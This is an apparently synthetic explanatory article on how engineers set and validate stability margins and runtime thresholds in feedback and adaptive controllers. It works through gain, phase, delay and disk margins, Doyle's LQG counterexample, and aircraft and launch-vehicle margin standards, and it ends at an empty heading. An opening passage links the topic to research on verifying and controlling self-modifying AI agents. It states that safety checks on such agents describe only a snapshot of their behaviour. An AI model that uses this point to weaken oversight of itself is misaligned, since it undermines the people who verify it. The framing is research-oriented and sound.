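# Safety Margins and Runtime Thresholds in Adaptive Control: How They Are Set and Validated

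## Feedback control, model error and what a margin protects against

A control system measures a physical process and acts on it to keep it near a desired condition. A thermostat does this for the temperature of a room, and an autopilot does it for the attitude of an aircraft. Engineers design such systems with a mathematical model of the process. Because no model is exact, they leave a safety margin, which is the distance between the system's normal operating condition and the nearest one where it would be unstable or unsafe. The margin is a number, such as a factor of 2 in amplification, that the designers compute before the system enters service.

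If the controller never changes, that number continues to describe it for as long as it runs. But some controllers adjust their own parameters during operation. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces seventy years of research on them. Can one fixed number establish that such a system is still safe after it changes?

Researchers now ask the same thing about AI agents that can rewrite parts of themselves. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that control of such an agent becomes a "snapshot property", which describes its present behaviour but not how it might behave after later edits. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, asks whether a safety gate can admit useful self-modifications without limit while the total risk stays bounded.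 *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems* (2026) considers AI with authority to change a controller's parameters, strategies or objectives during operation, and asks what kind of dynamical system an analyst must then study. Control engineers have worked for much longer on the simplest version of the problem, a controller that retunes itself, and most of the usable evidence comes from their work.

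### The loop and its model

Engineers call the physical system under control the plant. In a feedback loop, the controller reads sensors on the plant, compares the reading with the desired value and sends a correction to the plant's actuators, which changes the next reading. *Feedback Systems* (Åström and Murray, 2008) calls a loop stable when bounded disturbances produce only bounded errors. For example, a gust tips an aircraft by a limited amount, and the error does not keep growing.

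Feedback compensates for much of what designers do not know about the plant. Åström and Murray show a cruise control bringing a car from 25 to 30 metres per second in about five seconds, whether the car weighs 1,000 kg or 3,000 kg. The controller does not need a value for the weight because it keeps correcting whatever error remains. However, a loop that would be harmless with prompt corrections can oscillate, or run away, when they come late or are too strong. In a shower at the end of a long pipe, for example, the hot water arrives late, so the user turns the tap too far and then overcorrects the other way.

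Whether that happens depends on the real plant, but the designer can only calculate with the model. *An Introduction to Disk Margins* (Seiler, Packard and Gahinet, 2020) describes margins as "safety factors" for the mismatch between the two. It illustrates the mismatch by plotting measurements from many hard disk drives over the simple model used to design their controller. The measurements match the model at low frequencies, but above a certain frequency the real drives differ from it in both the strength and the timing of their response. Control engineers call behaviour that the design model leaves out, such as structural vibration or actuator lag, unmodelled dynamics. It tends to matter most at high frequencies, so a margin that is ample for a slow controller may be too small for a fast one on the same drive.

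### Gain, phase and delay margin

Suppose a small sinusoidal ripple enters the loop. After one trip through the controller and plant, it returns with a different size and a delay. The ratio of the returning size to the original is the loop's gain at that frequency, and the delay, measured in degrees with 360 to a full cycle, is its phase lag. The controller opposes whatever deviation it measures, so its correction counteracts a ripple that returns with little lag. A ripple that returns with 180 degrees of lag is half a cycle late, so its peaks and troughs are swapped and the correction reinforces it. If it also returns at its original size, it continues indefinitely, and the loop is at the boundary of stability.

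Stability margins measure how far a control loop is from the stability boundary. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's amplification can change before the loop becomes unstable; a margin of 6 dB is a factor of about 2. The phase margin is the extra phase lag, in degrees, that the loop can tolerate, and the delay margin is the extra time delay, in seconds. Phase and delay margins are not interchangeable, because a delay of a tenth of a second is a larger fraction of a fast cycle than of a slow one and so adds more phase lag.

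Gain can also be too low. Seiler and colleagues define a lower gain limit alongside the upper one, and it matters for plants that are unstable when left alone. The Wright brothers' Flyer was such a plant: according to Åström and Murray it would crash if the pilot let go of the stick. Too weak a correction is as fatal there as too strong a one. (Gain and phase margins each vary one thing at a time; disk margins allow for both changing at once.)

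### An integrator with a delay

Take the simplest plant in which all this can happen, an integrator. Its output is the running total of its input, as the level in a tank is the running total of what has flowed in. Let x be the deviation from the desired level. The controller orders a flow proportional to the deviation, with gain k, and the order takes effect after a delay τ of 0.1 s:

dx/dt = −k · x(t − τ)

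A ripple of angular frequency ω (in radians per second) returns from its trip multiplied by k/ω. The integrator contributes 90 degrees of lag at every frequency. The delay leaves the size of the ripple alone and adds a lag of ωτ radians. The total reaches 180 degrees when ωτ = π/2, which for a delay of 0.1 s means ω = 15.7, a cycle of 0.4 s. The ripple returns at full size at that frequency if k equals ω, so the loop reaches the boundary of stability at

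k = π/(2 × 0.1) = 15.7 per second.

Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, describes the full range of behaviour for this equation, which after scaling depends only on the product kτ. Up to kτ = 1/e, about 0.37, a deviation can die away without overshooting. Between 1/e and π/2 it oscillates, but the oscillations shrink. At π/2 the oscillations can persist unchanged, and above π/2 they grow without bound. With a delay of 0.1 s, the two boundaries are k = 3.7 and k = 15.7.

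If k is half the limit, or 7.85, the gain can double before the loop reaches the edge of instability. This is a gain margin of 2, or 6 dB. The ripple that returns at full size now has ω = 7.85. At that frequency the delay adds 0.785 radians, or 45 degrees, to the integrator's 90, which leaves a phase margin of 45 degrees. A further 0.1 s of delay would use up those 45 degrees, so the delay margin is 0.1 s and the delay can also double. Åström and Murray give a gain margin of 2 to 5 and a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees as reasonable values. Both margins here fall within those ranges, though the gain margin is at the low end.

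| Gain k (per second) | Gain margin | Phase margin | Delay margin | Standing error, relative to k = 7.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.93 | 12 dB | 67.5° | 0.30 s | 2.0 |
| 7.85 | 6 dB | 45° | 0.10 s | 1.0 |
| 11.1 | 3 dB | 26° | 0.04 s | 0.7 |
| 15.7 | 0 dB | 0° | 0 s | never settles |

The last column shows the drawback of lowering the gain, a larger standing error. If the tank has a steady leak, the level settles where the controller's order balances the leak, at a deviation equal to the leak divided by the gain k. Halving the gain doubles both the margin and this error.

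### Robust and adaptive controllers

All these figures assume that the delay stays at 0.1 s. Åström and Murray use the same loop in an exercise as a much simplified model of internet congestion control, and warn that the delay in that application may change significantly during operation. If it grows to 0.2 s, a controller with k = 7.85 has no margin left.

A robust controller handles this with fixed settings designed for a bounded range of plants. If the delay can be anywhere up to 0.2 s, the designer picks k = 3.93, which keeps a 6 dB margin in the worst case. The loop is then slower than necessary when the delay is short, and the guarantee does not cover a delay of 0.5 s.

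An adaptive controller changes its parameters to suit the plant. If it measures the delay τ accurately and sets the gain k to 0.785/τ, it keeps a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of 45 degrees at every delay. The textbook exercise is to prove that some choice of gain can hold a required margin in this way. But if the measured delay is half the true one, the gain is twice as high as it should be and the loop is on the stability boundary. The margin that used to cover changes in the plant now has to cover errors in the controller's measurements of the plant.

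Landau, Lozano and colleagues (2011), in *Adaptive Control*, would call that rule gain scheduling, a lookup from a measured condition to a controller setting, with no check on whether the new setting works. They define an adaptive control system more strictly, as one that measures its own performance, compares it with the desired performance and adjusts the controller to reduce the difference. These adjustments form a second feedback loop around the first, and the rule for making them, called the adaptive law, can have instabilities of its own.

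The paper compares fixed and adaptive controllers in simulation on a lightly damped plant whose natural frequency drops from 1 to 0.6 radians per second partway through. The design model leaves out a fast component of the plant, as design models usually do. A conventional fixed controller tuned to the original plant performs badly after the drop. A robust fixed controller is slightly slower at the start but remains acceptable throughout. When an adaptive law retunes the conventional controller, the original performance returns after a transient, but a high-frequency oscillation remains. The paper attributes this oscillation to the component missing from the model. Filtering the signals used for adaptation removes the oscillation but slows the adaptation a little. Adding the standard adaptive law to the robust controller avoids the oscillation without filtering and gives a smaller initial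 peak, though the final performance is no better than the robust controller's on the original plant.

This example covers one plant and one change, chosen to illustrate a textbook, so it is weak evidence about success rates, but the mechanism is general. A robust controller behaves as designed at once, whereas an adaptive one first goes through a period in which its parameters are wrong. Landau and colleagues advise doing the robust design first and adding adaptation to it. They also state that adaptive control has to assume that, for every plant that may occur, some setting of the controller's parameters achieves the required performance. The adaptive law only searches for that setting, so an adaptive controller also depends on a prior judgement about which plants are possible.

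### Three numbers that are easy to confuse

People use "safety margin" loosely for at least three different numbers, and a good deal of confusion about self-changing systems starts there.

A design margin, such as the 6 dB at k = 7.85, is a property of a particular controller and model, and engineers check it before operation. If the margin is too small, ordinary model error can push the loop into oscillation. Too large a margin makes the controller sluggish and leaves the standing error shown in the table. On a plant like the Flyer, a designer who keeps lowering the gain to be safe will eventually go below its lower limit.

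A conservatism factor is the number by which engineers tighten a limit, or enlarge an assumed error, to cover what they do not know. For example, if bench tests on only a few units give a delay of 0.1 s, engineers might multiply it by 1.5 and design for 0.15 s. The highest calculated stable gain then falls from 15.7 to 10.5, and keeping 6 dB below that gives k = 5.24. If the true delay is 0.1 s after all, the real gain margin is a factor of 3, or 9.5 dB, because the two allowances multiply. When several teams each add their own factor, nobody may notice how much performance has been lost. Using a factor too small for the real uncertainty is worse, because the real gain margin can then be less than the 6 dB recorded in the design file.

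A runtime threshold is the value of a measured quantity at which a monitor acts while the system runs. Landau and colleagues note that adaptive systems in practice often have a monitoring level above the adaptation loop, which decides whether conditions still allow the loop to work correctly. In the example, the monitor could measure the delay and hand the plant to a simpler, already verified backup controller once the delay passes 0.15 s. With k = 7.85 the loop goes unstable at 0.2 s, so the threshold leaves 0.05 s for measurement error and the hand-over itself. A threshold of 0.11 s would trip on harmless fluctuations and keep replacing a working controller with a slower one, while a threshold of 0.25 s would let the oscillations grow before the monitor acted.

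The 0.15 s threshold is suitable only for the gain the engineers assumed when they chose it. Suppose an adaptive law raises k to 11.1, perhaps because the standing error was too large. The loop now becomes unstable at a delay of 0.141 s. If the delay reached 0.145 s, a monitor still using the 0.15 s threshold would raise no alarm, even though the oscillations would already be growing.

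## Gain, phase and disk margins of a fixed controller

Gain margin measures how far a loop is from instability when only its gain changes, and phase margin does the same for phase. A real plant can differ from its model in both at once, and in several places, so a loop with large gain and phase margins can still be close to instability.

### One change at a time

Seiler and colleagues illustrate the standard calculation with this loop:

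L(s) = 25 / (s³ + 10s² + 10s + 10)

The loop's transfer function, L(s), describes how one pass around the loop changes a sine wave. At angular frequency ω, its value is L(jω), where j is the square root of −1. This is a complex number whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the phase shift. The loop is on the boundary of stability if L(jω) equals −1 at some frequency, which means the wave returns at full size with 180 degrees of lag.

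With s = jω the denominator becomes 10(1 − ω²) + jω(10 − ω²). The second term vanishes at ω = √10 ≈ 3.16, where L is 25/(−90), or about −0.28. Multiplying the gain by 90/25 = 3.6 would bring L to −1, so the upper gain margin is 3.6. Lowering the gain never destabilises this loop, so the lower limit is zero. L has magnitude 1 at 1.78 radians per second, where the phase lag is 150.9 degrees, so the phase margin is 29.1 degrees. Dividing this margin, 0.508 radians, by 1.78 radians per second gives a delay margin of about 0.285 s.

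Each of these numbers assumes that everything else in the model is right. To drop that assumption, multiply the loop by a complex number f, whose length changes the gain and whose angle changes the phase. If the model is exact, f = 1. The loop reaches the boundary when fL = −1, or f = −1/L, and each frequency gives a different combination of gain and lag that does this:

| Gain multiplied by | Extra phase lag | Equivalent extra delay |
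|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29.1° | 0.285 s |
| 1.23 | 23° | 0.21 s |
| 2.13 | 10° | 0.07 s |
| 3.6 | 0° | 0 s |

The first and last rows give the phase and gain margins, respectively. In the second row, the gain is 23% too high, well within the 260% margin, but the tolerable delay has fallen by a quarter.

Seiler and colleagues also give an extreme case, a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees whose gain can fall to 0.2 or rise to 2.1 times its nominal value. These margins are good by ordinary standards, but substituting ω = 2.34 into the loop's formula shows that a gain increase of about 8% combined with 6 degrees of extra lag is enough to reach the stability boundary.

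That loop is a ratio of two seventh-degree polynomials, with sixteen coefficients. An engineer adjusting a few settings by hand from a graph of L would be unlikely to arrive at it, because simple controllers do not have enough freedom to shape the curve that way. An optimisation program has that freedom, and can improve both margins by moving the two points on the curve where engineers measure them, while another part of the curve moves closer to −1. A target that contains only the two margins does not penalise such a design.

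### Optimal design without a margin

Optimisation can even produce a controller with almost no gain margin in the ordinary sense. The classic method, linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control, takes a linear model with random disturbances and calculates the controller that minimises an average cost made up of squared deviations and squared control effort. If the controller can measure every variable of the plant exactly, the resulting loop always has at least 60 degrees of phase margin and 6 dB of gain margin. Usually, though, it has to estimate some variables from noisy sensors. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that no margins are guaranteed in that case.

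His counterexample is an unstable plant with two internal variables, one actuator and one sensor. Suppose the real actuator is m times as strong as the modelled one. Stability then requires

m < 1 + 1/(gh), where g = 2 + √(4 + q) and h = 2 + √(4 + w).

Here q is the weight that the designer puts on deviations, and w is the assumed intensity of the disturbances. The loop fails if the actuator is 5.6% stronger than modeled when q and w are both 1, and if it is just 0.09% stronger when both are 1,000. Designers of the time often raised both settings, hoping to make a loop less sensitive to errors, but in this example that removes almost all of an already small margin. Doyle adds that stable plants can have the same problem.

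The controller is still optimal, but for the model. The cost has no term for the model being wrong, so the calculation can exploit details of the model that the real plant does not share. A set of calculations titled *doyle counterexample* compares several controllers on this plant. At q = w = 1 the optimal one has a phase margin of 9 degrees, while a simple three-term (PID) controller has 46 degrees and no upper gain limit at all. (The PID controller acts much faster, though, so its delay margin is only 0.077 s, against 0.132 s for the optimal controller.)

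A controller learned from data can have the same small margins. *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement learning* (2018) gives a version of Doyle's example in which the optimal controller fails if the gain rises by 0.07%. A learning algorithm that minimised the cost would arrive at that controller. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound on the excess cost of any algorithm that designs an LQG controller from a fixed set of recorded data. The bound is high for variants of Doyle's example, so any such algorithm needs a lot of data to come close to the optimal cost.

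### The disk margin

The disk margin measures distance from the boundary in all combinations of gain and phase at once. It starts from a set of possible errors f:

f = (1 + ½(1 − σ)δ) / (1 − ½(1 + σ)δ), for every complex number δ shorter than α.

Plotted in the complex plane, these values of f normally fill a disk around the point f = 1. The number α sets the size of the disk. The number σ, called the skew, shifts it to one side. If σ = 0, the gain can rise and fall by the same factor: a disk of size 2/3, for example, covers every gain from half to double, and up to 37 degrees of phase change at the nominal gain. A negative σ allows for larger falls than rises, and a positive σ the reverse. For a chosen skew, the disk margin is the largest α for which the loop stays stable whatever f in the disk turns out to be true. The formula is

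α_max = 1 / ‖S + (σ − 1)/2‖

S is the loop's sensitivity, 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at each frequency. The double bars denote the largest magnitude of the enclosed expression over all frequencies. If L comes close to −1 at some frequency, 1 + L is small there, so S is large and the margin is small. When σ = 1, the margin equals the shortest distance from the curve of L to −1.

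The proof uses the small-gain theorem, which applies to a loop made of two stable parts, a known part M and an unknown part Δ. If the gain of M times the gain of Δ is below 1 at every frequency, a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, and the loop is stable. NASA's *Robust Stability With Unstructured Uncertainty* (2025), a workshop lecture, proves this and a converse, that if the permitted gain of Δ exceeds 1/‖M‖, some permitted Δ makes the loop unstable.

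To apply the theorem, put the definition of f into the boundary condition fL = −1 and rearrange. The result is

(S + (σ − 1)/2) · δ = 1

so the unknown δ is in a loop with M = S + (σ − 1)/2. If δ is shorter than 1/‖M‖, the left side is shorter than 1 at every frequency and the equation has no solution. The loop is stable at δ = 0, where the model is exact, and its behaviour changes continuously as δ grows. It cannot become unstable without passing through the boundary, and for these values of δ it never gets there. For the converse, take the frequency where M is largest and set δ = 1/M. That δ solves the equation, and a real component, such as a change of gain plus a delay, can produce it. The formula therefore gives the exact size of the largest safe disk.

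For the first loop with σ = 0, the magnitude of S − ½ peaks at 2.18 near ω = 1.94, so the disk margin is 1/2.18 = 0.46. This guarantees stability for any gain factor between 0.63 and 1.59 if the phase is unchanged, for any phase change up to 25.8 degrees if the gain is unchanged, and for all combinations inside the disk. The point f = 1.128 − 0.483j lies on the edge of the disk and represents a gain increase of 23% with 23 degrees of lag, as in the second row of the table above. Seiler and colleagues turn this value of f into a simple filter that engineers can insert in a detailed simulation to see how the worst error would affect the full nonlinear system. The same formula gives a disk margin of only about 0.13 for their extreme loop, despite its 45 degrees of phase margin.

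### Several loops at once

Most vehicles have more than one actuator and sensor. The simplest way to check their stability margins is one loop at a time, varying the gain or phase at a single actuator and assuming that the others match the model. MathWorks' *MIMO Stability Margins for Spinning Satellite* presents a well-known case in which this method misses an instability. The satellite spins about its long axis, and a controller uses two torques to regulate the rotation rates about the other two axes. Tested alone, each loop behaves as a pure integrator, with an infinite gain margin and a phase margin of 90 degrees. However, the satellite is unstable if the first actuator is 10% weaker than modelled and the second 10% stronger.

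The equations of motion make the reason visible. Let f₁ and f₂ be the two gain errors, both positive. The loop is stable exactly when

f₁f₂ + 100(1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) > 0

The factor of 100 comes from the strong coupling that the spin creates between the two axes. If either gain is exactly 1, the second term disappears and the other gain can take any positive value, so testing one loop at a time gives perfect results. If both gains are too high, the second term is positive and does not destabilize the system. But when one is 10% low and the other 10% high, the sum is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and the system is unstable. The deviation doubles only about every 140 seconds, so a short simulation could miss it.

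A multi-loop disk margin is the size of the largest disk in which the factors f at all chosen points can vary independently without making the closed loop unstable. For the satellite's two actuators it is 0.0997, which corresponds to gain changes of about 10% or phase changes of 5.7 degrees. Allowing errors at the two sensors as well reduces the tolerable gain change to about 5%.

The satellite is an extreme case of a common effect. NASA's *Multi-loop Disk Margins* (2025) examines a fast inner loop nested inside a slower outer one, an arrangement often used in flight controllers. With bandwidths of 30 and 5 radians per second, the disk margin is about 1.2 for errors at either point alone and 0.84 for errors at both. Raising the outer loop's bandwidth to 15 radians per second reduces the separate margins to 0.80 and 0.61, and the joint margin to 0.37. According to the lecture, multi-loop margins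 also tend to shrink as engineers add inputs and outputs, so a value that is reasonable for one loop may be unattainable for a large system.

Calculating a joint margin requires a new measure of gain, because the errors now form a matrix Δ with a particular pattern. Separate errors at two actuators, for example, give a matrix with two entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Doyle (1985), in *Structured Uncertainty in Control System Design*, reviews the structured singular value, μ, which he had introduced for this purpose. At a given frequency, μ is 1 divided by the size of the smallest Δ of the permitted pattern that puts the loop on the stability boundary, where the determinant of I − MΔ is zero (I is the identity matrix). The multi-loop disk margin is 1 divided by the largest μ at any frequency, just as the margin of a single loop is 1 divided by the largest magnitude of M.

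### Conservatism

The small-gain theorem is exact for the set of errors that the engineer gives it. The difficulty is that this set may include errors that the real plant cannot have. The condition is then only sufficient: if a loop passes, it is stable for every real error, but if it fails, it may be stable for all of them anyway. Engineers call such a test conservative, and its conservatism is the gap between what it guarantees and what the system can really withstand. (It is not the same as a conservatism factor, which engineers add on purpose.)

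The first loop's balanced disk guarantees stability only for gains down to 0.63, although the loop is stable at any lower gain. Suppose the engineers know that the plant's gain may fall by half, perhaps because an actuator loses power, but will never rise by more than 30%. The balanced disk does not cover a gain of 0.5, so the loop fails the test. With a skew of −2, the same formula gives a disk that covers gains from 0.40 to 1.37. This includes the whole expected range, so the loop passes. The controller and plant are the same in both tests, but the second disk fits the real errors better.

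With several channels, the gap can be much larger. NASA's *Robustness Analysis Examples Using the Structured Singular Value (𝜇)* (2025) analyzes a plant with two integrators in which the second input also feeds strongly into the first output. If Δ can be any matrix, the stability margin is only 0.196, because a small leak from the first actuator command into the second input closes a new path around the plant. A leak of 20% with reversed sign is enough to start an oscillation. If the two actuators have separate errors and nothing leaks between them, the loop is stable for every pair of positive gains, and its multi-loop disk margin is 1.996 out of a possible 2. The two margins use different scales, so their ratio means little. But if the actuators have gain errors of up to 25% and no leakage, the loop fails the test with an unrestricted Δ even though it remains stable.

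Doyle points out that a test of that kind can be "arbitrarily conservative" when the errors have structure, but it is not always so. For the spinning satellite, an unrestricted Δ gives a margin of 0.0995, practically the same as the 0.0997 for separate actuator errors, so the satellite is fragile under either description. Where a structured description does give a larger margin, that margin can be trusted only if the description is true. If the two actuators share a power supply, a leak between them may be quite possible, and a plant with a calculated margin of 1.996 can oscillate if the calculation ruled out that leak.

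A more detailed model of the errors can also reveal risks that gain and phase margins miss. In an example from NASA's lecture on the small-gain theorem, the model error is 10% at low frequencies and grows above 2 radians per second. A controller with a bandwidth of 6 radians per second has a phase margin of 91 degrees and can tolerate 3.3 times the assumed error. A faster controller, with a bandwidth of 30 radians per second, still has a phase margin of 76 degrees, but 70% of the assumed error can destabilise it.

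The lecture on the structured singular value compares two controllers for a plant with a lightly damped vibration at 13 radians per second. One reduces its gain at all high frequencies, and the other uses a notch, a filter that removes a narrow band around the vibration. The notch design has the larger phase margin, 65 degrees against 55, and a gain margin of 2.31. NASA then allows the vibration's frequency and damping to vary. The first controller tolerates errors of about 63% in both, but the notch design tolerates only about 3.7%. If the vibration drops from 13 to 12.5 radians per second, it falls outside the band that the filter removes, and the loop can become unstable. Checking for this requires an error model that includes the vibration's frequency and damping, because a disk around f = 1 is too general to represent them well.

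A more detailed error model makes the calculation harder. Computing μ exactly is difficult in general, so engineers calculate upper and lower bounds. Doyle reported that in extensive trials with errors free to vary in both gain and phase, the two bounds had never differed by more than about 15%. He also warned that the upper bound can be far above the true value when several errors are real physical parameters, such as a mass or a vibration frequency. The guaranteed margin is calculated from the upper bound, so a loose bound makes the margin conservative again.

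*Robust H∞ Controller Design For INDI-Controlled Quadrotor Using Online Parameter Identification* (2026) analyses a drone with 16 uncertain parameters. The bounds on the worst-case disk margins did not converge, so the paper reports each margin as a range. The requirement was a phase margin of at least 17.5 degrees in the worst case. The worst parameter combination found by a search meets this requirement, but a search can miss a worse one. The guaranteed margins are too low to rule out a permitted combination that violates the requirement.

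## How engineers choose the size of the required margin

The usual requirement for piloted military aircraft is 6 dB of gain margin and 45 degrees of phase margin. Both figures appear in MIL-F-9490D, a flight control specification that the US Air Force issued in June 1975. SAE, an engineering standards body, replaced it with AS94900 in 2007. According to *Achieving the Best Compromise between Stability Margins and Disturbance Rejection Performance* (Mansur, Lusardi and colleagues, 2009), the current rules still require an aircraft to have these margins in its most critical configuration and flight condition.

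### Where 6 dB and 45 degrees come from

The 1975 specification has a whole table of margins, and the familiar pair is only its middle row. The requirement depends on the airspeed and on the frequency of the mode concerned. (A mode is a natural pattern of motion, such as a slow pitching oscillation or the bending of a wing.)

| Frequency of the mode | Normal operating speeds | Limit airspeed |
|---|---|---|
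| Below 0.06 Hz | 4.5 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 20° |
| From 0.06 Hz to the first structural vibration | 6 dB, 45° | 4.5 dB, 30° |
| Above the first structural vibration | 8 dB, 60° | 6 dB, 45° |

Engineers check these margins one feedback path at a time, holding the others at their nominal values, so a controller like the spinning satellite's would pass the check.

Townsend and Raymond (1975), in *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D*, explain why designs need margins. The equations and data behind a design contain errors. Components vary when new and change as they wear, and mechanics make mistakes in calibration and adjustment. Aircraft also undergo small modifications over years of service. Together these can change the stability margins significantly, so the original design should allow for some of them.

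The required margins in the table rise with frequency because high-frequency modelling errors are hard to find, whereas ground and flight tests can correct most low-frequency errors. The margins fall at the limit airspeed because the Air Force was willing to accept less stability outside the normal operating range.

None of this determines the specific values of 6 dB and 45°, which Townsend and Raymond justify from experience. They write that these values lie in the range used in "previous successful procurements" and consider them the minimum for largely trouble-free service. For a stationary aircraft, where the specification requires 6 dB, they cite one source that recommends 6 dB and another that recommends 12 dB. The success of aircraft with margins of about 6 dB shows that 6 dB was enough for them, but not whether 4 dB would have been too little.

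The Air Force then had two manufacturers check the specification against aircraft they had already built. The Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Validation of MIL-F-9490D* (1977) summarises the results. Northrop compared the specification, paragraph by paragraph, with test data and analyses for the YF-17, a prototype fighter, and Lockheed did the same for the C-5A, a large transport. Northrop judged the stability margin requirement good as it stood, even though the YF-17 only partly complied with it. Lockheed found that the C-5A complied fully but considered the requirement too strict. Northrop also wanted more research on stability margins, in particular real-time simulation of structural vibrations that interact with the control system.

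Both companies worked from existing records, and neither tested reduced margins in flight. They had designed both aircraft to requirements based on the previous edition, MIL-F-9490C, so the exercise mostly compared the new edition with the design practice it was based on.

### Launch vehicles and the two sets of targets

Rocket designers accept a smaller phase margin than aircraft designers. NASA's *Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reduction Considerations*, a technical bulletin from 2022, gives these targets:

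| | Nominal model | With parameters varied |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid body | 6 dB, 30° | 3 dB, 20° |
| Flexible modes, gain-stabilised | 12 dB | 6 dB |
| Flexible modes, phase-stabilised | 45° | 30° |

Flexible modes are vibrations of the vehicle's structure. To gain-stabilise a mode, engineers filter the loop so heavily at the mode's frequency that the returning signal is too weak to sustain the vibration, whatever the signal's phase. With a 12 dB margin, the signal could be up to four times as strong as modelled and still be too weak. To phase-stabilise a mode, engineers leave the gain high and set the signal's timing so that the controller damps the vibration. NASA suggests phase stabilisation only for well-characterised low-frequency modes.

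These targets also rest largely on past practice. In *Treatment of Launch Vehicle Flight Control Stability Margin Reductions for Crewed Missions*, Dennehy, VanZwieten and Wall (2022) note that NASA has guidelines for launch-vehicle flight control but no agency-wide standard. Crewed vehicles have always kept at least 30 degrees of rigid-body phase margin in the nominal model. Besides continuity, the paper gives two technical reasons for keeping this minimum. It limits overshoot during manoeuvres, and it covers delays from unidentified sources.

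The right-hand column of the table is for dispersed analysis, in which engineers vary uncertain parameters, such as aerodynamic coefficients and vibration frequencies, over their expected ranges and calculate the margins for each combination. Pei and Newsom, in *Robust Stability Analysis of the Space Launch System Control Design*, describe gain and phase margins as a form of unstructured uncertainty, meaning an allowance not tied to any particular cause. In the nominal model, this allowance has to cover the known variation in parameters as well as everything the model leaves out. Dispersed analysis accounts for the parameter variation explicitly, so the target can be lower because the margin only has to cover what the model leaves out.

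If engineers required the full nominal margin in the dispersed model too, they would count known variation twice, because the size of that margin already allows for it. For example, the tank with a delayed controller becomes unstable at a gain of k = 15.7. Suppose its valve may be up to 3 dB, or 41%, stronger than modelled. With k = 7.85, the margin is 6 dB in the nominal model and 3 dB with the strongest valve. To keep 6 dB with the strongest valve, the engineers would need 9 dB in the nominal model. They would have to lower k to 5.6, which would increase the standing error by 41%.

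Engineers need both the nominal and the dispersed targets. If the valve could be 5 dB too strong, a design with a nominal margin of 6 dB would pass the nominal test but have only 1 dB left in the worst case. If the valve could vary by only 1 dB, a design with a nominal margin of 4 dB would pass the dispersed test but have little margin left for variations the engineers had not considered.

### When a vehicle falls short

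A rocket may miss these targets because, for example, propellant sloshes in its tanks. NASA may still accept such a vehicle, but asks for more analysis. The engineers have to explain the physics behind the low margin and check that rules of thumb, linear and nonlinear calculations, and flight data agree. They vary the parameters to find which matter most, and simulate deliberately harsh cases to see what an instability would do. They also have to compare alternative controllers to show that the chosen one strikes the right balance among the risks to the whole vehicle.

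Dennehy and colleagues take one kind of harsh case from the Space Shuttle programme, in which the simulated vehicle receives an abrupt steering command one way and then the other, at amplitudes of up to 3 degrees. In another kind, the simulation starts with the propellant already sloshing. NASA (2022) recommends automating such simulations for slosh and running them even when the linear margins indicate stability.

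Some instabilities have much worse consequences than others. Slosh in a smooth-walled tank can take so long to double that it barely grows before the vehicle leaves the unstable part of its flight, whereas a rigid-body instability diverges rapidly. A standard list of margins does not reflect how bad each instability would be, so a well-analysed exception can be reasonable. But engineers can only simulate problems they have thought of. Dennehy and colleagues warn that harsh cases cannot exercise "unknown unknowns", which they regard as key contributors to many flight failures, and that margins exist to guard against these unknowns.

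### Fitting the requirement to measured errors

Engineers can also measure how far real hardware departs from the model and require stability for every error of that size. MIL-F-9490D already allowed a version of this. With the Air Force's approval, a manufacturer could estimate the range of gain and phase errors to expect in service, choose an acceptable probability of exceeding that range based on how critical the function was, and derive its own margins from the range. These margins had to be at least half of those in the standard table, which reflected past experience. Mansur and colleagues report a similar allowance in the current rules, under which margins may fall by up to 50% when engineers evaluate the effect of large uncertainties.

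A more general method uses the frequency responses of many units. At each frequency, the engineers divide each unit's measured response by the model's. The ratio is 1 if the two match, and otherwise it is a complex number like the factor f used to define the disk margin. Let r(ω) be the largest distance of any unit's ratio from 1. The uncertainty set then consists of all errors within that distance, which form a disk at each frequency. By the small-gain theorem, the loop is stable for every error in the set if

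r(ω) · |L(jω)| < |1 + L(jω)| at every frequency,

provided that the errors do not change how many unstable modes the plant has by itself. The right side is the distance from L to the critical value −1, and the left side is the furthest that an error can move L.

At the crossover frequency, where |L| = 1, this condition sets a minimum phase margin of 2 · arcsin(r/2):

| Largest error r at crossover | Phase margin needed |
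|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° |
| 0.5 | 29° |
| 0.75 | 44° |
| 1.0 | 60° |
| 1.5 | 97° |

The customary 45 degrees therefore corresponds to an error of about 77% at crossover. Where the error reaches 200%, no phase margin is enough, and the designer must keep the loop gain small instead. A gain below 1/(1 + r), where r is the relative error, always satisfies the condition. For an error of 300% (r = 3), the gain must be below one quarter, or about 12 dB below unity, which is what NASA asks for in gain-stabilised flexible modes.

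A single required margin therefore cannot suit every frequency. In the hard-disk measurements presented by Seiler and colleagues, the design model is accurate only up to 2 or 3 radians per second on a normalised scale. A phase margin of 45 degrees may be enough if the controller's bandwidth stays below this range, but not if a designer pushes it higher. A requirement strict enough for the higher-bandwidth controller would needlessly slow the lower-bandwidth one. The three rows in the 1975 table are a rough way of dealing with this problem.

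Mansur and colleagues found a large error in the gain margin predicted by their helicopter model, even though they had derived the model from flight data and corrected it against further flights. In roll, the model predicted 7.3 dB, and flight tests gave 7.0 dB. In yaw, it predicted 13.2 dB, but the tests gave only 5.5 dB. This 7.7 dB difference is a factor of 2.4, more than the entire 6 dB requirement, although the model and aircraft agreed well between 1.5 and 4.5 radians per second. The team traced the discrepancy to a dynamic mode missing from the model.

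If engineers had fitted the uncertainty set to measurements, it would have included that error, but such a set covers only the units and conditions they have tested. They can enlarge it by a conservatism factor to allow for untested ones, though choosing that factor again takes judgement.

### What a larger margin costs

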